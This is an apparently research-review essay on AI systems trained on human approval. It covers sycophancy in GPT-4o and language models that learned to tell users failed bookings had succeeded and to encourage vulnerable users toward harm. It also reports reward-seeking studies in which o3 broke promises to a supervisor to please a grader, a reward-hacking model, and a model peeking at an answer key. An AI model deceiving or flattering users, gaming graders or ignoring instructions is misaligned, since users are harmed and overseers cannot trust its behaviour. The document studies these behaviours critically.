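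The evidence on how people and animals learn to value foods supports this account better than it supports a built-in taste for ice cream. The account also makes ice cream an odd example, because its sugar and fat do supply the energy that sweetness used to signal. A diet drink would separate the cue from the state more clearly.

But Pope's advice is easier to follow for acts that developers can foresee. If a smile detector gives rewards automatically, it will reward the first successful act of coercion before anyone can withhold the reward. The AI might also find coercion attractive before it has ever succeeded at it. Someone who has never tasted gelato will order it after hearing that it is like ice cream, and an AI that has long been rewarded for smiles could make a similar inference about a new way of producing them.

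## What AI systems trained on approval have done

Developers have trained AI systems on people's smiles, thumbs-up clicks and choices between answers. Some of these systems behave in ways that earn approval without deserving it. Researchers can show this by comparing a system's answers with the facts or with the user's interests. Showing that a system is motivated by approval is much harder. A chatbot that flatters may have learned a habit of agreeing, or it may be imitating agreeable people in its training text. An experimenter testing for a motive has to change what the system believes will earn approval and see whether its behaviour changes too.

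### Drawings that make people smile

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) tried something close to Hibbard's plan on a small scale. They used Sketch RNN, a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a drawing of, say, a cat or a rhinoceros. In a pilot with seven people, viewers' faces showed more contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and more amusement (0.55) at drawings that got higher ratings. The researchers then showed 334 drawings to 28 people while software measured their expressions through a webcam. They trained one network to predict the expressions from the 128 numbers, and another to adjust the numbers so that the predicted expressions became happier.

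The drawings improved. New viewers who compared the two versions preferred the retrained program's drawings 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. The retrained program drew cats with larger, smiling faces with whiskers, and its rhinoceroses looked more like rhinoceroses.

Smiles were still an unreliable guide to the quality of any one drawing. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own face in the webcam window, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. The program couldn't exploit any of this because it could change only the drawing. Jaques and colleagues suggest that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against human interests. Their experiment doesn't test that claim, since Yudkowsky's argument also implies that a system too weak to get smiles any other way would behave well.

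### Approval from people who can be misled

A language model has more ways to win approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users. Each round of training made the model more likely to give replies like the approved ones, and the next round used new conversations with the updated model.

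In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved when it encouraged them. The model had been through safety training and almost never encouraged such users at first, but it learned to within a few rounds.

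Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The background notes for these users implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users approved of sound advice. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give the rest sound advice.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1, and that vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, approve only of encouragement, while other users approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 per conversation, and encouraging everyone scores −0.96. A model that treats the two groups differently scores 1. That is only 0.04 more than giving everyone sound advice, but no user gives this model a thumbs-down.

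The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers also gave the trained models a private space for reasoning. Some of the reasoning looked like a strategy for manipulating the user, but the models mostly used the space to justify whatever training had rewarded. This is closer to a habit with a justification than to a plan for winning approval, although written reasoning may not reveal what produced the behaviour. Williams and colleagues designed the users so that what they approved of conflicted with what benefited them, so the results show what training can do when there is such a conflict, but not how often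 it occurs among real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users' ratings contributed to a failure in GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the version released on 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

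OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the primary signal and 8 on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.4. If each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.5, so training favours flattery even though the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

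OpenAI's checks before the launch depended partly on the same kind of approval. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

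OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the new signal. The thumbs-up data probably made the model more sycophantic, but it's unclear how much of the change they caused. The episode doesn't show that the model wanted approval, since training on these rewards could have produced flattery as a habit.

### A simulated user's feelings as the reward

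A thumbs-up is only a sign that someone is pleased, so a developer might try to reward the feeling itself. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, did this with simulated people. A language model played a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, it updated a score from 0 to 100 for how the user felt. The reward for a conversation was

r = e/100,

where e is the score at the end. On a benchmark of supportive conversations, training raised a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. The share of conversations that left the simulated user with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent, and the model kept most of its ability in mathematics and coding.

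The benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, and by default the same language model plays the user in both. The score therefore largely measures how well the model learned to get its reward. In everyday chat, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, and 30 per cent of conversations still ended badly. Models trained to reply without first writing out their reasoning tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

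Wang and colleagues based the reward on the simulated user's emotional state instead of a smile or a click, so in one sense they attached it to the state and not the cue. But no real person was in that state, and what cheers up a simulated user may not cheer up a real one. A user can also feel better without being better off, as when the therapy users in the 2024 experiments were pleased when the chatbot encouraged them to take drugs.

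### Sycophancy in 2026

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests models at different stages of training for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, repeating the user's opinion, and protecting the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas. Early work by Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

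Current models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave more considerations for the user's view than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the increase since 2024 has been small and could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found little sycophancy on average. More sycophantic answers got worse marks for truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.40. This is weak evidence that flattery makes answers less accurate, because a single AI judge gave both marks at the same time and 94 per cent of the answers got the best possible mark for truthfulness.

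Sycophancy rates also depend on wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which models' sycophancy differed substantially depending on whether the user asked a question or made an assertion. It also cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" changed models' answers 46 per cent of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Some of these changes may not be sycophantic, because people often ask "are you sure?" when they have spotted a mistake, and a model trained on human text could have learned to treat the question as evidence of one.

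### Whether models pursue reward itself

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a motive by changing what models believed about the grader, the person or program that scores a model's behaviour during training. They trained a model on invented documents stating either that the grader rewards one kind of behaviour or that it rewards the opposite, then put the model in the same situation after each kind of training. Only the belief differed, as in the experiments that labelled a sympathetic reply as human or AI.

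Apollo Research carried out a study with OpenAI and reports results for two stages in the training of OpenAI's o3. In one situation, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
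|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke fewer promises than the earlier one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, whereas a model that had only become more dishonest would have broken more in both cases. Its written reasoning often showed that it was choosing what the grader would reward. In another test, the researchers trained a model to engage in reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way its designers did not want. This raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 per cent.

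Turner argues that reward shapes what an agent wants without necessarily being what it wants. That may be true of many agents, but the later version of o3 acted as if it wanted the grader's approval. It could have wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. OpenAI says its definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish the two. The model might also have treated the grader's preference as a clue to what the task required. Højmark and colleagues tested cases where the grader's preference conflicted with what users or developers wanted, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

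*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend. As training continued, a model gave more weight to hints about reward and less to direct instructions. It often identified a situation as an alignment test and still took the misaligned action, so it was not merely trying to impress safety testers.

OpenAI cites reports that several models newer than o3, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, also reasoned about what graders wanted during training without special prompting. A model can act on beliefs about what graders want without mentioning them, so its written reasoning is a poor measure of how much it seeks reward. All this evidence concerns graders in training, so it doesn't show whether the same models would go out of their way to please an ordinary user who has no influence on their training.

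### Inputs that models prefer to almost anything else

Richard Ren and colleagues searched directly for things that models like, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes. They gave models pairs of conversations, images or sounds and asked which had made them happier. From many such answers, they estimated an average utility μ for each item and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. In the standard version of this method, the probability of choosing item A over item B is

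P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has an average utility of 2, B has 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time.

The researchers then made images to score as highly as possible. They started with 256 × 256 pixels of random noise, calculated how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's preference, and moved every pixel a little in the direction that raised it. If x is the list of pixel values and u(x) the preference score, each step is roughly

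x ← x + η∇u(x),

where ∇u(x) shows how steeply the score rises with each pixel value and η sets the size of the step. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the research, one model's score for an image rose from about −2 to 4.5 over 500 steps. It overtook the best natural image after about 75.

The finished images still look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces and a smiling woman with a laughing baby. Models ranked the images above at least 97 per cent of 644 written descriptions, which included "cancer is cured". In another test, a model chose 100 times among four unlabelled options, each leading to a different kind of image. Three models chose the option with the optimised images 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, whereas random choice would give 25 per cent.

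Ren's team also used reinforcement learning to produce text that models would prefer. One such text lists warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. When given contrived choices, models picked the optimised text over saving a human life.

Like Tinbergen's red rod, the images get a stronger response than natural objects while barely resembling them. The search that produced them kept whatever increased the response, as a ranked feed does, but it could adjust every pixel instead of only choosing among posts that people have written. The images are close to Yudkowsky's molecular smiley face, because a model's output describes smiley faces where a person sees none.

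The choice over saving a life is less alarming than it sounds because it was hypothetical. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* also reports that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. A person might enjoy reading about a cosy afternoon more than reading that cancer has been cured, and still give up all such afternoons for a cure. A better test would make the model give up something it was working for, such as finishing a user's task.

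### False kittens

The images may also be adversarial examples, inputs adjusted to make a network misread them. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. These changes work because their effects add up. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, so if adjusting each one raises a score by 0.00005, adjusting them all raises it by almost 10.

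On this reading, the model misidentifies the noise as a kitten, and its preference for kittens is unchanged. This fits the learned-concept view, since the preference is still for kittens and the error is in perception.

Ren's team report that the images, which were optimised to raise preference scores, also raised models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made their writing more cheerful. The researchers take this as evidence that the different measures reflect one underlying property. But if the models mistook the images for kittens and smiling families, they should also report more happiness and write more cheerfully, so misperception could explain these changes. The images did not make the models worse at mathematics or coding, which rules out general confusion but not a mistake about what is in the picture.

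The images scored higher than the best natural pictures, which misperception alone doesn't easily explain. If the model merely saw a kitten in the noise, the image should have scored about as well as a photograph of one. The noise may activate the concept of a kitten more strongly than any real kitten does, or activate several attractive concepts at once. It would then be both an adversarial example and a superstimulus.

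An image optimised for one model had little or no effect on others, so each image seems to depend on details of a single network. The red rod, by contrast, appeals to chicks of several gull species. A further test would be to tell a model that the image is noise designed to appeal to it. If its preference then disappeared, the preference would depend on how the model interpreted the image.

### Preference and pleasure

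A model may consistently prefer an image without finding it pleasant. The philosopher Iwan Williams argues in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) that reports of preference can't distinguish pleasure from having a goal, judging one event to be better than another, or playing a character who is pleased. In the experiments with conversations, Ren's team placed finished transcripts in the model's context as if it had taken part in them. The model could have said which conversation made its character happier without having felt anything, as an actor could about scenes in a play.

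Training on approval makes it more plausible that models are role-playing when they describe their own wellbeing. According to *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), Ren and colleagues accept that people's ratings may have taught models what to say about it. If raters preferred an assistant that sounded grateful when thanked, the model may simply have learned to sound grateful.

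Ren's team also gave models a command that ended the conversation, and models tended to use it more in conversations they rated as unpleasant. Iwan Williams considers this closer to a test of displeasure, since animals try to escape from pain. But a model might also end a conversation because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate. The link between the ratings and use of the command was also much stronger in some models than in others. The experiment did not test the equivalent for pleasure, which is whether a model acts to get more of something. The choice among four options partly did, because the models kept returning to the optimised images. They may still have wanted the images without liking them, a distinction that also matters for men with compulsive sexual behaviour.

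### Points in a maze and a sense of success

To study how reward changes a model's internal activity, Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov (2026) trained small language models to navigate a maze whose tiles were emojis with no particularly pleasant or unpleasant associations. One emoji earned points and another lost them. The researchers averaged each model's activity on moves that ended on the rewarded emoji and subtracted its average activity on other moves, then did the same for the penalised emoji. The two patterns were nearly opposite, as if both outcomes lay on a single scale from good to bad.

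The scale also applied outside the maze. When researchers told a model that its answer to a mathematics question was right, its activity moved towards the rewarded end. When they added the penalised pattern to its activity, the model became less confident, refused more requests and repeatedly interrupted sound reasoning to doubt itself. This had the same effects on models never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the scale existed before the maze training, which only attached the new emojis to it. They call it a functional welfare axis, an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals, and do not claim that the model feels anything. AI Beat (2026) reports that the results held across different training methods and families of models.

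This favours the learned-concept view. The model came to represent the emoji as a case of things going well, though the points could have produced only a habit of moving towards it. The model had presumably learned the idea of things going well from human text. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result by Berg and Kaiser. One model's internal sense of good and bad hardly affected its choices after it had learned only from text, but began to influence them during later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on preferences therefore seems to have given an existing concept control over the model's choices.

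However, the maze experiment doesn't establish that the concept motivates the model. Iwan Williams points out that a calm chess player can track who is winning without feeling pleasure or displeasure. The points also adjusted the model's connections directly during training, so the model could have learned the maze without using the scale. The rewarded emoji always earned points, so the training results would look the same whether the model valued the emoji or success. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the emojis had swapped values. A model that valued success should then change its route at once.

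Most of the strong effects also appeared only when researchers altered a model's activity artificially. Jhaveri and colleagues tested a more natural influence by repeatedly rejecting the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. The model showed more signs of frustration and broke rules more often, and the rate at which it looked at the answer key rose by 38 points. Withholding approval can therefore change a model's behaviour within a conversation. The model may have been trying to gain approval, but it may also have been trying to find the right answer after being told that its own was wrong.

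### How these systems differ from animals

A gull chick pecks at red before it has ever seen a bill, but a language model has read about smiles, praise, exams and cheating before it gets its first reward, so it may have learned its response to approval largely from people. A model can also learn about a reward by reading, whereas an animal has to encounter the reward or something that signals it. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, invented documents about the grader were enough to change what models did. An AI trained without human text, as Silver intends, would lack what other models learn from reading and might be more like the chick.

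Language models also have no equivalent of the gut's check on sweet drinks. Someone who believes a chatbot has booked their flight gives it a thumbs-up, then learns at the airport that it hasn't. By then, developers have already used the rating to train the model. A later check on approval exists only if developers build one, and they can weaken it by accident, as OpenAI did.

Developers can, however, change the reward itself. Selection took many generations to make some birds reject cuckoo chicks, while OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days. But developers have to notice a problem before they can correct it, and the first users to try the update had liked it. A correction can also favour behaviour that is harder to detect. Filtering sometimes did this in the 2024 experiments, much as fairy-wrens favoured better mimics by rejecting unconvincing cuckoo chicks.
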